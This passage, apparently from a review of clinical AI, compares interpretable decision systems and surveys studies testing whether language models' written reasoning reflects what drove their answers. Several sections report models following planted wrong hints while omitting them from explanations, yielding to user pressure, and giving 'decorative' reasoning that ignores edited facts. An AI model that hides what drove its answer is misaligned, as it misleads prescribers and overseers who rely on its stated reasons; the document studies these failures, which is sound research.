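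Ceftriaxone and cefazolin are both cephalosporins, and ciprofloxacin is not. A doctor who saw only the final order might wonder why the patient was getting ciprofloxacin. With the log, she can see that the allergy ruled out the agent's preferred drug. If she knows the allergy entry is a mistake, she can correct it and run the order again.

But the allergy check is itself a judgment by the model, which flags a drug when its score reaches 0.5. Cefazolin's molecule has a different side chain from cefaclor's, so some allergy specialists would allow cefazolin for a patient like this. The log can't show whether the model took the side chains into account or treats all cephalosporins alike.

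### What a fixed menu leaves out

A model that only scores listed options can't invent a drug or a test, but it also can't recommend anything that isn't listed. Decision2Care's regimens come from combinations that doctors at one Boston hospital had ordered on patients' first day, so the list reflects that hospital's habits. A new drug, or an unusual combination for a patient with several allergies, may never appear on it.

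The log doesn't show whether a suitable drug is missing from the menu. The probabilities always add up to 1, so unless the menu includes "none of these", one drug will rank first even if every option is poor. If nobody at the hospital had ordered fosfomycin for a bladder infection on the first day, the 67-year-old woman's log would show a high probability for another antibiotic. Bao and colleagues suggest that a generative model could propose the options for the decision model to score, which would widen the menu but bring back the risk of invented options.

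### Removing a finding and running the case again

An agent can rerun a case in seconds, so a reviewer can delete a result and see whether the decision changes. Bao and colleagues did this for diagnosis by removing one source of information at a time from the completed records. In the 37 pancreatitis cases with results for lipase and amylase, the two enzymes doctors measure to diagnose it, removing those results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source didn't change it. Across all diseases, removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24 points in the cases that had them. Removing routine blood tests, the examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less.

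Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on treatment, keeping the diagnosis fixed. When they removed the electrolyte, kidney and glucose results, the average probability of ordering electrolyte replacement fell by 0.33, and that of ordering glucose control fell by 0.23. But 264 of the 285 average changes they report were within 0.05 of zero, which suggests that the diagnosis alone settled most treatment categories. A small change can also mean that the same fact appears elsewhere in the record, and the test can't rule that out because it removes only one source at a time.

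The model's answers also vary slightly by chance. When Bao and colleagues repeated treatment questions on unchanged records, the probabilities moved by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 positive decisions crossed the 0.5 threshold. A single re-run is therefore weak evidence when the probability is close to 0.5.

These experiments are better evidence than a written rationale because they act on the system that made the decision. They show which inputs mattered, but not how the model turned them into a probability. Decision2Care's main decision model is Jev, from TypeSafe AI, but Bao and colleagues also ran the agent with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model, by reading off the probability of each answer letter. Diagnostic accuracy was about the same (87.2%), and so was the form of the log. If either model had learned to favor an antibiotic for a bad reason, the log would show only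 a high number next to that antibiotic.

### How good the decisions were

Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on past records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent that writes its reasoning and test requests as text, and ran MIRA-v2 on three language models.

| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | Documented care |
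|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 86.5% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% | |
| Drug decisions judged adherent to guidelines | 88.2% | 65.6% | 58.7% | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Median time per diagnosis | 2.2 s | 92.7 s | 92.4 s | 100.1 s | |

Decision2Care had a slight advantage in the diagnostic comparison because it received the recorded history directly, and in 164 admissions that history included events in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient whose instructions restricted what it could reveal about those events.

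The drug result, the most relevant one here, covers 355 admissions with seven diseases. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged adherence by comparing each category of drug order with guideline text. Much of Decision2Care's lead over the text-writing agents comes from supportive treatment. In cholecystitis, its decisions on intravenous fluids followed the guidelines in every case, compared with 4.5% to 71.8% for MIRA-v2 and 97.8% for the hospital's doctors. Decision2Care includes a question about fluids for every patient, whereas a text-writing agent has to mention them unprompted. The lead may therefore reflect the value of a checklist more than skill in choosing between drugs.

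Adherence differed significantly between Decision2Care and the doctors' documented first-day care in only two of 16 categories. Decision2Care's antibiotic decisions were adherent more often than the doctors' in appendicitis (97.2% against 66.0%) and pancreatitis (100% against 66.0%). For urinary tract infections, its antibiotic decisions were adherent in seven of ten admissions and the doctors' in nine of ten, but ten patients are too few to support a conclusion.

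A checklist also makes it easy to order too much. Decision2Care ordered a drug to prevent blood clots for 38 of the 60 patients whose doctors had not given them one. The doctors may have been wrong about some of these patients, but MIRA-v2 ordered such a drug for at most about one in ten of them.

Treatment also counted only for patients whom every system had diagnosed correctly. This is a reasonable way to isolate drug choice, but in practice patients are treated for whatever diagnosis the agent reaches. Decision2Care ordered antibiotics for 97.8% of the correctly diagnosed cholecystitis patients who needed them. Among all cholecystitis patients who needed them, it ordered them for 80.6%, below both Claude Sonnet 5 (91.9%) and the doctors (86.7%).

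### Deferral, and four confident errors

After each work-up, Decision2Care answers one more yes-or-no question, whether the proposed diagnosis is the main reason for the admission. If its confidence is too low, it defers the case, handing it to a clinician. Bao and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.70, which left about half the cases with the system.

The agent kept 269 of the 546 admissions and referred the rest to a clinician. It was right in 265 of the cases it kept (98.5%), and 67 of its 71 errors were among those it referred. MIRA-v2 measures confidence by how well five repeated work-ups agree. At its own published threshold, it kept a larger share of cases (54.9% to 62.8%) and was right in 96.0% to 98.4% of them.

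Nearly half of the cases that Decision2Care kept were appendicitis. It kept 130 of the 148 appendicitis cases and got all 130 right. Across the other 11 diseases, it kept 139 of 398 cases and got 135 right (97%). It kept only one of 18 urinary tract infections, one of 21 pneumonias and none of 13 cases of heart failure, so a hospital would still need a doctor for almost all of those. The confidence question also covers only the diagnosis, so a patient with a confident diagnosis could still get a doubtful drug.

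The agent's confidence fell when Bao and colleagues replaced the results that confirm each disease with normal ones, and it kept only 4.2% of cases. It was right in 84.3% of those, which still left three to five errors per run, about as many as with the true results.

The four errors that the agent kept in the main run all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, a single imaging report raised the agent's confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. For example, one patient with pancreatitis had an ultrasound report that called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ordering a pancreatic enzyme test. In another case, the report on a scan taken the day after gallbladder surgery described bleeding in the abdomen. The agent gave the bleeding as its diagnosis, but the reference diagnosis was the cholecystitis that had led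 to the operation, so this is arguably a disagreement about labels.

When Bao and colleagues deleted the report and repeated the diagnosis, three of the four diagnoses were correct. The pancreatitis case was still misdiagnosed, but adding the patient's lipase result lowered confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a doctor. This is useful for reviewing mistakes afterward, but it doesn't give the agent a way to avoid them, because imaging reports usually help and only someone who already suspects an error would know which report to delete.

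### Letting a solver decide

In Decision2Care, the model that supplies the probabilities is hidden. VERDICT, a system from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), doesn't use a model for the final decision, which is whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial rather than which treatment to recommend. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logic, but a solver derives the decision. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true at once. VERDICT runs its code for every patient, unlike MedGuideX, which learned from guideline code but answers without running it.

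Suppose the 67-year-old woman wants to join an invented trial of a new antibiotic. VERDICT would sort the trial's conditions by where their values come from:

| Trial condition | Her value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR of 45 or more | No, it is 38 | Observed in the record |
| No penicillin allergy | No, she has one | Observed in the record |
| No liver disease | Yes | Imputed, under a policy that unrecorded diseases are absent |
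| Can return for a check-up | Unknown | Unresolved |

She is eligible if the trial's requirements and all her observed and imputed values can be true together. They can't, because the trial requires an eGFR of at least 45 and the value used for her is 38, so she is ineligible.

The solver then looks for her pivotal conditions, the smallest set of values in S that would have to change to make her eligible. Here they are her eGFR and her allergy, since changing only one would leave her excluded. The solver also lists what it had to assume about unresolved conditions, in this case that she can return. Finally, a language model puts the result into prose.

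For unresolved conditions, the solver assumes the values that would make the patient eligible. In one of the paper's examples, a 65-year-old man with signs of a pulmonary embolism came out as eligible although his record confirmed only one inclusion criterion, his age. The rationale listed 12 items to check at his visit. "Eligible" there means that nothing known rules him out, which is sensible for a first screening, but a prescribing system that treated an unknown allergy the same way would be dangerous.

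### The pivotal flip rate

If a system's stated reasons really determined its decision, then changing the facts behind them should reverse it. The pivotal flip rate measures how often this happens:

pivotal flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[d′ⱼ ≠ dⱼ]

Here dⱼ is the decision in case j, d′ⱼ is the decision after an edit that makes the stated pivotal conditions false, and n is the number of cases tested. A system can fail because its stated reasons did not affect the decision, or because they were incomplete and an unstated reason would have excluded the patient anyway.

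The experiment covered patients whom each system had rejected. One language model edited the patient's record to remove the stated reasons for rejection, another threw out faulty edits, and the system then judged the edited record. Here are the results for systems that decide in text:

| System | Language model | Pivotal flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
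| Step-by-step prompt | GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| Single prompt that asks what would have to change | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| Single prompt | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| Zero-shot patient matching | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

Even the best of these still rejected about a third of the patients when the reasons it had given for rejecting them no longer applied. Asking directly what would have to change helped only a little. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may do better, although GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1.

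VERDICT is mathematically proven to reverse 100% of its decisions, but only if the edit is made directly to the logical statements. When VERDICT had to translate an edited record from scratch, as the other systems did, it reversed 84.3%. A clinician checked a sample of the edits and accepted only seven of VERDICT's 15. Adjusting for this gave rates of 80.9% for VERDICT and 72.7% for the best text-based system. Their 95% intervals, 56.0% to 95.0% and 65.0% to 82.3%, overlap so much that the experiment doesn't establish an advantage for VERDICT on real text.

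### Translation errors and missing facts

The solver didn't make VERDICT less accurate at judging eligibility. On 363 patient-trial pairs from TREC 2021, a public benchmark, VERDICT's F1 with GPT-5-mini was 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best text-based system. It also led with the two other language models tested there, and with all three on a second benchmark of 552 pairs. But using a solver doesn't guarantee accuracy, since another system that used one scored only 0.700 on TREC 2021 with GPT-5-mini.

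With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official TREC judgments in 59 of the 363 cases, and the researchers traced each one:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| VERDICT filled in a missing fact differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| The benchmark judged relevance more loosely than strict eligibility | 14 |
| VERDICT mistranslated the text | 10 |
| A criterion couldn't be decided from a patient's record | 3 |
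| Part of the trial description was missing | 1 |

Mistranslation thus changed 2.8% of all decisions, but it probably affects a larger share of rationales. A separate audit found 94.3% of the translated criteria fully correct, and the median trial has nine criteria. If errors occur independently, about four trials in ten would contain at least one flawed criterion. Most of these flaws wouldn't change the decision, but they could still give a reader a wrong reason for it.

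Missing facts caused three times as many disagreements as mistranslation. VERDICT at least applies one explicit policy to missing facts. Text-based systems often didn't follow the policy even when they had the value it implied for each missing fact, and they reached the required decision in only 71% to 81% of cases.

A single clinician also compared VERDICT's rationales with those of two text-based systems, without being told which was which. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 comparisons with zero-shot patient matching and rated the other three as ties. Against the single-prompt system, VERDICT won 11, tied two and lost three. These preferences show that one reader found the rationales useful, which is evidence of plausibility. The evidence for their faithfulness comes from the solver and the flip test.

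### Guideline rules with adjustable weights

Solvers apply every rule strictly, which suits trial criteria better than bedside treatment, where guidelines leave room for judgment. *Delphi*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Tao, Qin and colleagues, instead gives each rule a weight. Their system recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Some of its rules come from clinical guidelines, and others describe patterns that a neural network learned from past patients.

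One example rule recommends a medium dose of vasopressor if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. For a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg and a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L, the system scores how well each condition fits, using the same function σ as POETREE's soft questions:

- Low blood pressure: σ((65 − 55)/5) = 0.88
- High lactate: σ((3.8 − 2.5)/2) = 0.66

It multiplies these to get 0.58, then multiplies the result by the rule's learned weight of 0.8 to get a support of 0.46. (Tao and colleagues round the first two numbers to 0.9 and 0.7, which gives 0.50.) The system then combines the rules' support with a neural network's estimate of each treatment's value and picks the best-scoring treatment.

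Nothing in this calculation blocks a treatment, although Tao and colleagues call the rules safety constraints and guardrails. A high enough neural estimate can outweigh a guideline rule, and training can shrink a rule's weight. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the explanation. It receives the neural estimates and the active rules with their weights, which is far more information than the sepsis narrator built by Kumar and colleagues receives. It could still attribute a choice to the guideline when the neural estimate made the difference.

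The evidence that Delphi's treatments are better is mixed. Delphi's main off-policy estimate was 1.47, compared with 0.94 for the best of the older systems. When Tao and colleagues averaged the estimate over repeated resamples of the patients, Delphi scored 0.78 and one version of the AI Clinician scored 0.87. Removing the rules lowered the main estimate to 0.91 but slightly raised the resampled one, to 0.80. The results table gives no effective sample sizes, so it's hard to judge how reliable these estimates are.

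Eight intensive-care physicians rated treatments for 50 patients without being told whether Delphi or a doctor had chosen them. On a seven-point scale, they gave Delphi's choices 5.01 for safety and 5.40 for understandability, compared with 4.54 and 4.96 for the doctors' choices. Their most common reasons for rejecting Delphi's advice were that it left out key factors (30%) or was too simple (25%). Unclear explanations accounted for another 20%.

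### What each design guarantees

| System | What the design guarantees | Where error can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | The logged probabilities and rules produced the action | The model's probabilities, the menu of options, the patient's record |
| VERDICT | The decision follows from the translated facts, and changing the pivotal ones reverses it | The translation, the policy on missing facts, the final prose |
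| Delphi | The rules contribute to the choice | The neural estimates, the rules' weights, the separately written explanation |

The three systems would respond differently if the 67-year-old woman's penicillin allergy were missing from her record. Decision2Care's allergy check would probably pass pivmecillinam, and the log would show that the check ran and raised no flag, which might reassure a prescriber more than no check at all. A prescribing system built like VERDICT would have to mark her allergy status as imputed or unresolved, so the prescriber could see the gap among its assumptions and ask her about it. That works only if the translation distinguishes a blank field from a note that she has no allergies. In a system built like Delphi, the allergy would matter only if someone had written a rule about it, and even with the allergy on record, a high neural estimate for pivmecillinam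 could outweigh that rule.

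## Tests of whether the stated reasons drive the decision

When a language model explains a drug recommendation in prose, researchers test the explanation by changing the case, running the model again and seeing what changes in its output. They do this because the model has no solver or log to consult. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* applied one such measure, the pivotal flip rate, to decisions about trial eligibility. Most other medical tests use exam questions, and few involve prescribing.

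### Four ways to interfere

Take the language model that recommended fosfomycin for the 67-year-old woman, citing her eGFR of 38, her recent trimethoprim and her penicillin allergy. Researchers could test those reasons in four ways:

| Test | Change | What should happen if the rationale is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a stated reason | Black out the eGFR in her record | The recommendation may change, since the model has lost a fact it relied on |
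| Edit a clinical fact | Raise the eGFR from 38 to 60 | The model recommends nitrofurantoin and cites the new value |
| Corrupt the chain of thought | Change the model's own text to "her eGFR is 60" and let it finish | The recommendation follows the altered text |
| Plant a hint | Add "the consultant prefers pivmecillinam" | If the model switches to pivmecillinam, it mentions the consultant |

Changing a fact is usually a better test than removing it. With the eGFR removed, a model may infer poor kidney function from the patient's age of 67 and recommend fosfomycin again, even though it used the eGFR the first time.

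The antibiotic tree passes the editing test on all three reasons, while a model that only copies the clinic's habit would pass on none.

### One edit, four outcomes

Raising the patient's eGFR to 60 may or may not change the recommendation, and the new rationale may or may not reflect the edit. The quotations are invented.

| | Rationale registers the new eGFR | Rationale misses it |
|---|---|---|
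| **Changes to nitrofurantoin** | "Her eGFR of 60 allows nitrofurantoin." Kidney function probably mattered, as stated. | "Nitrofurantoin is a standard first choice." Kidney function mattered, but the rationale omits it. |
| **Stays with fosfomycin** | "Her eGFR is 60, but a single dose is easier to take." Low kidney function was not needed for the original choice. | "Her kidneys are too weak for nitrofurantoin." The rationale is now false, and the model may never have used the number. |

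What these outcomes mean depends on the edit. If her eGFR rose only from 38 to 41, the tree would still recommend fosfomycin. If her age changed from 67 to 75, the tree's recommendation and path would both stay the same, because the tree doesn't use age. A test that required every edit to have an effect would wrongly mark the tree as unfaithful.

The tree can never produce the top-right outcome, because an edit that changes its recommendation also changes its path, and the new path includes the edited fact.

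### Removing the quoted evidence

Afolabi and colleagues ran the removal test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 American medical licensing questions from the MedQA collection. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a marker for redacted text and asked the question again.

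Their main measure is causal density, the average share of a model's steps whose removal changes its answer:

causal density = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ 1[yᵢ₍₋ₜ₎ ≠ yᵢ]

Causal density is the share of reasoning steps that change the model's answer when the evidence for that step alone is removed. It was 0.10 for ChatGPT, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude, so removing a single step left the answer unchanged about nine times in ten.

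The paper's accuracy figures show that removing steps harmed more answers than it improved, although the paper concludes the opposite. ChatGPT started with 92 right answers and eight wrong ones. On average, removing a step corrected 31% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the right ones, which means it fixed about 2.5 answers and broke about 4.6. Claude and Gemini also lost accuracy overall.

The low causal density is also weaker evidence than it looks. One question describes a baby boy with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large bubbles in his white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so a model that relied on the infections could still use that information.

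Even without such repetition, exam writers often include several clues to the same answer, so a real reason can make no difference when removed alone. The invented antibiotic trial excluded the 67-year-old woman for both her kidney function and her allergy. Removing either fact would leave her excluded, so causal density would be zero even though both reasons counted. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) add in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a changed answer doesn't prove the original explanation faithful either.

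### Removing one concept at a time

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, using 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed about five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn and counted it as causal if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the concepts were causal by this measure, with a higher rate for treatments (31.1%) than for symptoms (19.2%).

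The paper takes its title from the finding that concepts cited for wrong answers passed more often (39.8%) than those cited for correct answers (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

Chance offers a simpler explanation for part of this. Language models often give different answers to the same question when run twice, and the score counts any change after a deletion as an effect of the deletion. Bolla and colleagues also ran each unedited question ten times, which makes a rough comparison possible:

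| Model | Deletions that changed the answer | Unedited runs that departed from the model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 9% |

If the deletion runs used the same settings as the repeats, chance could explain nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score and much of MiniMax's. Chance would also raise the score for wrong answers, since these are often low-confidence answers that are likely to change even when nothing is deleted. Redundant clues would widen the difference by lowering the score for right answers. When an easy question has five clues to the answer, the model gets it right and still does after one clue is deleted.

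The paper's worked example raises the same doubt. GPT-4o-mini decided that a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Three of its five concepts passed, including "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Both are the model's own conclusions, and neither term appears in the printed case, although one answer option mentions low parathyroid hormone. It is unclear what the researchers deleted, and therefore why the answer changed.

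Bolla and colleagues report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. The measure probably counts the same idea in different words as two ideas, since even a single model's concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13% from one run to the next. The low overlap between models therefore may not mean that they agree for different reasons.

### Wrong hints

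Redundant clues are less of a problem in hint tests, because the researcher knows what was added. Afolabi and colleagues added an incorrect hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" when B was wrong, to the same 100 exam questions and asked for a short explanation followed by an answer.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
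| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | None detected |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | None detected |

Following the hint is understandable, since the prompt presents it as fact. The explanation is unfaithful when it gives the patient's symptoms as the reason for choosing B and omits the hint that caused the switch. Accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points, so the hint clearly determined many of these answers.

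Claude mentioned the hint more often but was no less likely to follow it. It followed the hint in about 80% of cases, whether or not it mentioned the hint. It never mentioned a correct hint, perhaps because a correct hint did not conflict with its own reading of the case. The software that counted mentions looked for phrases containing the word "hint", so it could have missed subtler admissions.

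In a clinic, the equivalent of the hint might be an old note saying that a colleague favored pivmecillinam. If the model recommended the drug because of that note but gave only medical reasons, the prescriber wouldn't know that it had repeated a colleague's opinion.

Not every irrelevant cue has this effect. Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three example questions in which the right answer was always option B. When B was wrong on the next question, the models chose it in only 1% or 2% of cases.

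Tests outside medicine show that the results depend on the kind of hint and on which text the researchers read. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed hints about what the user wanted to hear 45.5% of the time and acknowledged them 43.6% of the time. Many models write hidden "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that with improper hints, such as a leaked answer key, open-weight models had hint-related words in their thinking text but not in their answers in 62.7% of cases. The short explanations that Afolabi and colleagues read could therefore have omitted something in the hidden text.

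*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, reports more favorable results. It tested whether models gave in to pressure from the user and found that their reasoning and answers nearly always matched, with an average gap of 1.39% in single exchanges. But a model could pass this test by changing both its reasoning and its answer without ever naming the pressure as the cause.

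### When neither the reasoning nor the answer responds

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They edited clinical facts, corrupted the models' chains of thought, and collected about 364,000 responses.

One question was "Which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness?" Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Acute mountain sickness affects travelers who climb too fast, whereas the chronic form affects people who live at high altitude for years. The model chose acetazolamide again, and its chain of thought was still about acute mountain sickness.

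That choice may be defensible, because doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic form. But the written reasoning was about a different question from the one asked, so it couldn't help a reader judge whether the drug suited the chronic form.

Xu and colleagues call the share of edits with this outcome the chain-decoupling rate. They calculated it from edits to age, sex, severity and negation (for example, changing "reports" to "does not report"). The rate covers 10,615 edited questions across only the 11 open-weight models, because the researchers had not saved the reasoning of the other three.

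| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

The chain-decoupling rate was 72.9%. It was 74.3% when a language model judged the reasoning by meaning rather than by matching words. The rate ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B.

The 72.9% alone doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither found that the original answer had clearly become wrong, so keeping the answer was usually acceptable. Ignoring the new fact could also be acceptable if the fact was irrelevant to the question, as with the antibiotic tree and the woman's age. The rate doesn't separate those cases from ones like mountain sickness, where the reasoning got the question wrong.

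The 16.6% of cases where the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the edited fact are harder to excuse. These models ran without randomness, so the edit must have caused the new answer. When an edit changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the new fact only about one time in seven. The problem varies greatly between models, and Meditron-7B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 account for nearly half of the cases where the reasoning left the new fact out.

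The clinicians also reviewed 75 of the changed answers for harm. One judged 13 (17.3%) harmful and the other 25 (33.3%), and they agreed on ten of these. In one of the ten, changing the patient's age or sex led the model to treat a case that looked like sepsis as non-urgent.

### Corrupting the chain of thought

Xu and colleagues then altered the reasoning but kept the questions the same. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence, and had the model continue from there to an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. GPT-4o stayed at 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 82%.

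This is good evidence that the models didn't need that exact text to answer exam questions. They still had the question, so they could work out or recall the answer again. The rule for changing numbers also matches the "2" in "Step 2", not just doses, so some edits may have altered only a label. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean every answer stayed the same, since new errors and new corrections can cancel out.

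Written reasoning did matter for TxAgent, which looks up drug labels. An agent has to decide what to look up next, so it needs the reasoning more than a model that can answer an exam question from memory.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning in their tests "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check an answer.

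### How far the results carry over

Most of the models in these studies were small or old by late 2026. Xu and colleagues tested open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and commercial models including GPT-4o, from 2024. Afolabi and colleagues used leading models from 2025.

Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, then checked whether it did. On a movie dataset, the score for Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 0.285 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.543 at 72 billion, but on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was 0.500 at 7 billion and 0.493 at 72 billion.

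The tasks limit these experiments as much as the models do. MedQA questions are public, so models may have been trained on them. A model that has memorized an answer will keep it when a clue is removed, and will still write medical reasons for it. Its rationale would be unfaithful, but the experiment would be little evidence of how the model handles a new patient. In their review, revised in October 2026, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that removed reasoning steps, by Afolabi and colleagues. Bolla and colleagues' study is a second, and it also uses exam questions.

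### Editing the facts behind a drug warning

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to prescribing. It has 467 multiple-choice questions, all checked by experts and based on published drug-safety rules, such as the American Geriatrics Society's list of drugs that older people should avoid. Of these, 183 are counterfactual questions, which change a fact such as age, pregnancy or kidney function to alter whether a rule applies. Unlike most of Xu and colleagues' edits, these are meant to change the right answer.

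The 28 models gave a brief rationale and then an answer. They did better when a warning applied than when it no longer did:

| Model | Correct when the warning applies | Correct when it no longer applies | Both questions in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
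| Average of all 28 | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Hou and colleagues then read the rationales for wrong answers to questions where the warning should no longer have applied. The changed fact appeared in 85.6% of these rationales, but in 69.8% of cases the model still selected the same drugs as before. For the woman with the bladder infection, the model would mention her eGFR of 60 and still rule out nitrofurantoin because of her kidneys.

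Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the reasoning mostly failed to mention the edit. The questions probably explain part of the difference. Hou and colleagues asked directly about the fact they had edited, for example which painkiller needs a lower dose given the patient's kidney function, so a rationale could hardly avoid mentioning it. They also counted only wrong answers.

In one of their cases, a model's rationale included the right answer, but the model then chose a different one. A 73-year-old man with back pain had a creatinine clearance of 52 ml/minute. The rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol only when clearance is below 30. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, gave the clearance correctly and concluded that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose. It then added that tramadol can build up in people with moderate kidney impairment, and chose tramadol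 as its answer.

That last sentence may be a faithful account of the error, since general caution about kidney function would explain the answer. A pharmacist who knew the threshold could spot the mistake by reading that sentence, but a hurried prescriber who saw "52 ml/minute" near the top might assume the model had applied the rule correctly.

A model can also overlook a fact in the patient's record. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,547 multiple-choice questions built from real hospital prescriptions. GPT-5.4 chose the blood thinner enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. The allergy list was already in the prompt, but repeating it at the end corrected 85.4% of the errors that had violated an allergy. The study scored drug choices, not rationales, so it doesn't show what reasons the models would have given.

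Nobody appears to have published a test that changes facts about a patient, checks both the recommended drug and the written reasons, and covers the leading models of late 2026. The study by Hou and colleagues comes closest, but its questions are mostly about which listed drugs break a rule, and those answers are easier to score than an open choice of treatment.

### Evidence that explanations do carry information

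These tests all look for failures, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked for useful information in explanations. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, someone who reads that the model avoided nitrofurantoin because the patient's eGFR was 38 should be better able to guess its choice for a woman with an eGFR of 60.

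One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, using yes-or-no questions from seven datasets. Three of the datasets concerned health (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), and none concerned prescribing. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, once with its explanation and once without.

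The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. For example, an increase from 70% to 79% would be a gain of 30%, because it is 9 of the 30 percentage points available. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was highest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

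These cases make a positive result more likely than the earlier ones did. Each case describes a patient in a short list of facts taken from real data, and paired cases differ in at most two of those facts. The cases contain fewer redundant clues than an exam question, and the model is less likely to have memorized the answers. The measure also gives credit to an explanation that is partly right, whereas causal density counts a reason only if removing it changes the answer.

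A plausible explanation could help observers even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing models' explanations with those of different models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that other models lack. But the difference was small. The gain for the GPT-5 family was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with other models', and for Google's Gemma 3 it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Other models' explanations therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

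Mayne and colleagues also object that hint tests will have nothing to measure once models stop following hints. The three commercial models that Afolabi and colleagues tested still followed them, though the hint was unusually strong because it explicitly stated the correct answer.

Some explanations made observers' predictions worse. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers, including 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve and hit the men. In the breast cancer task, an explanation was 1.83 times as likely to mislead when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy.

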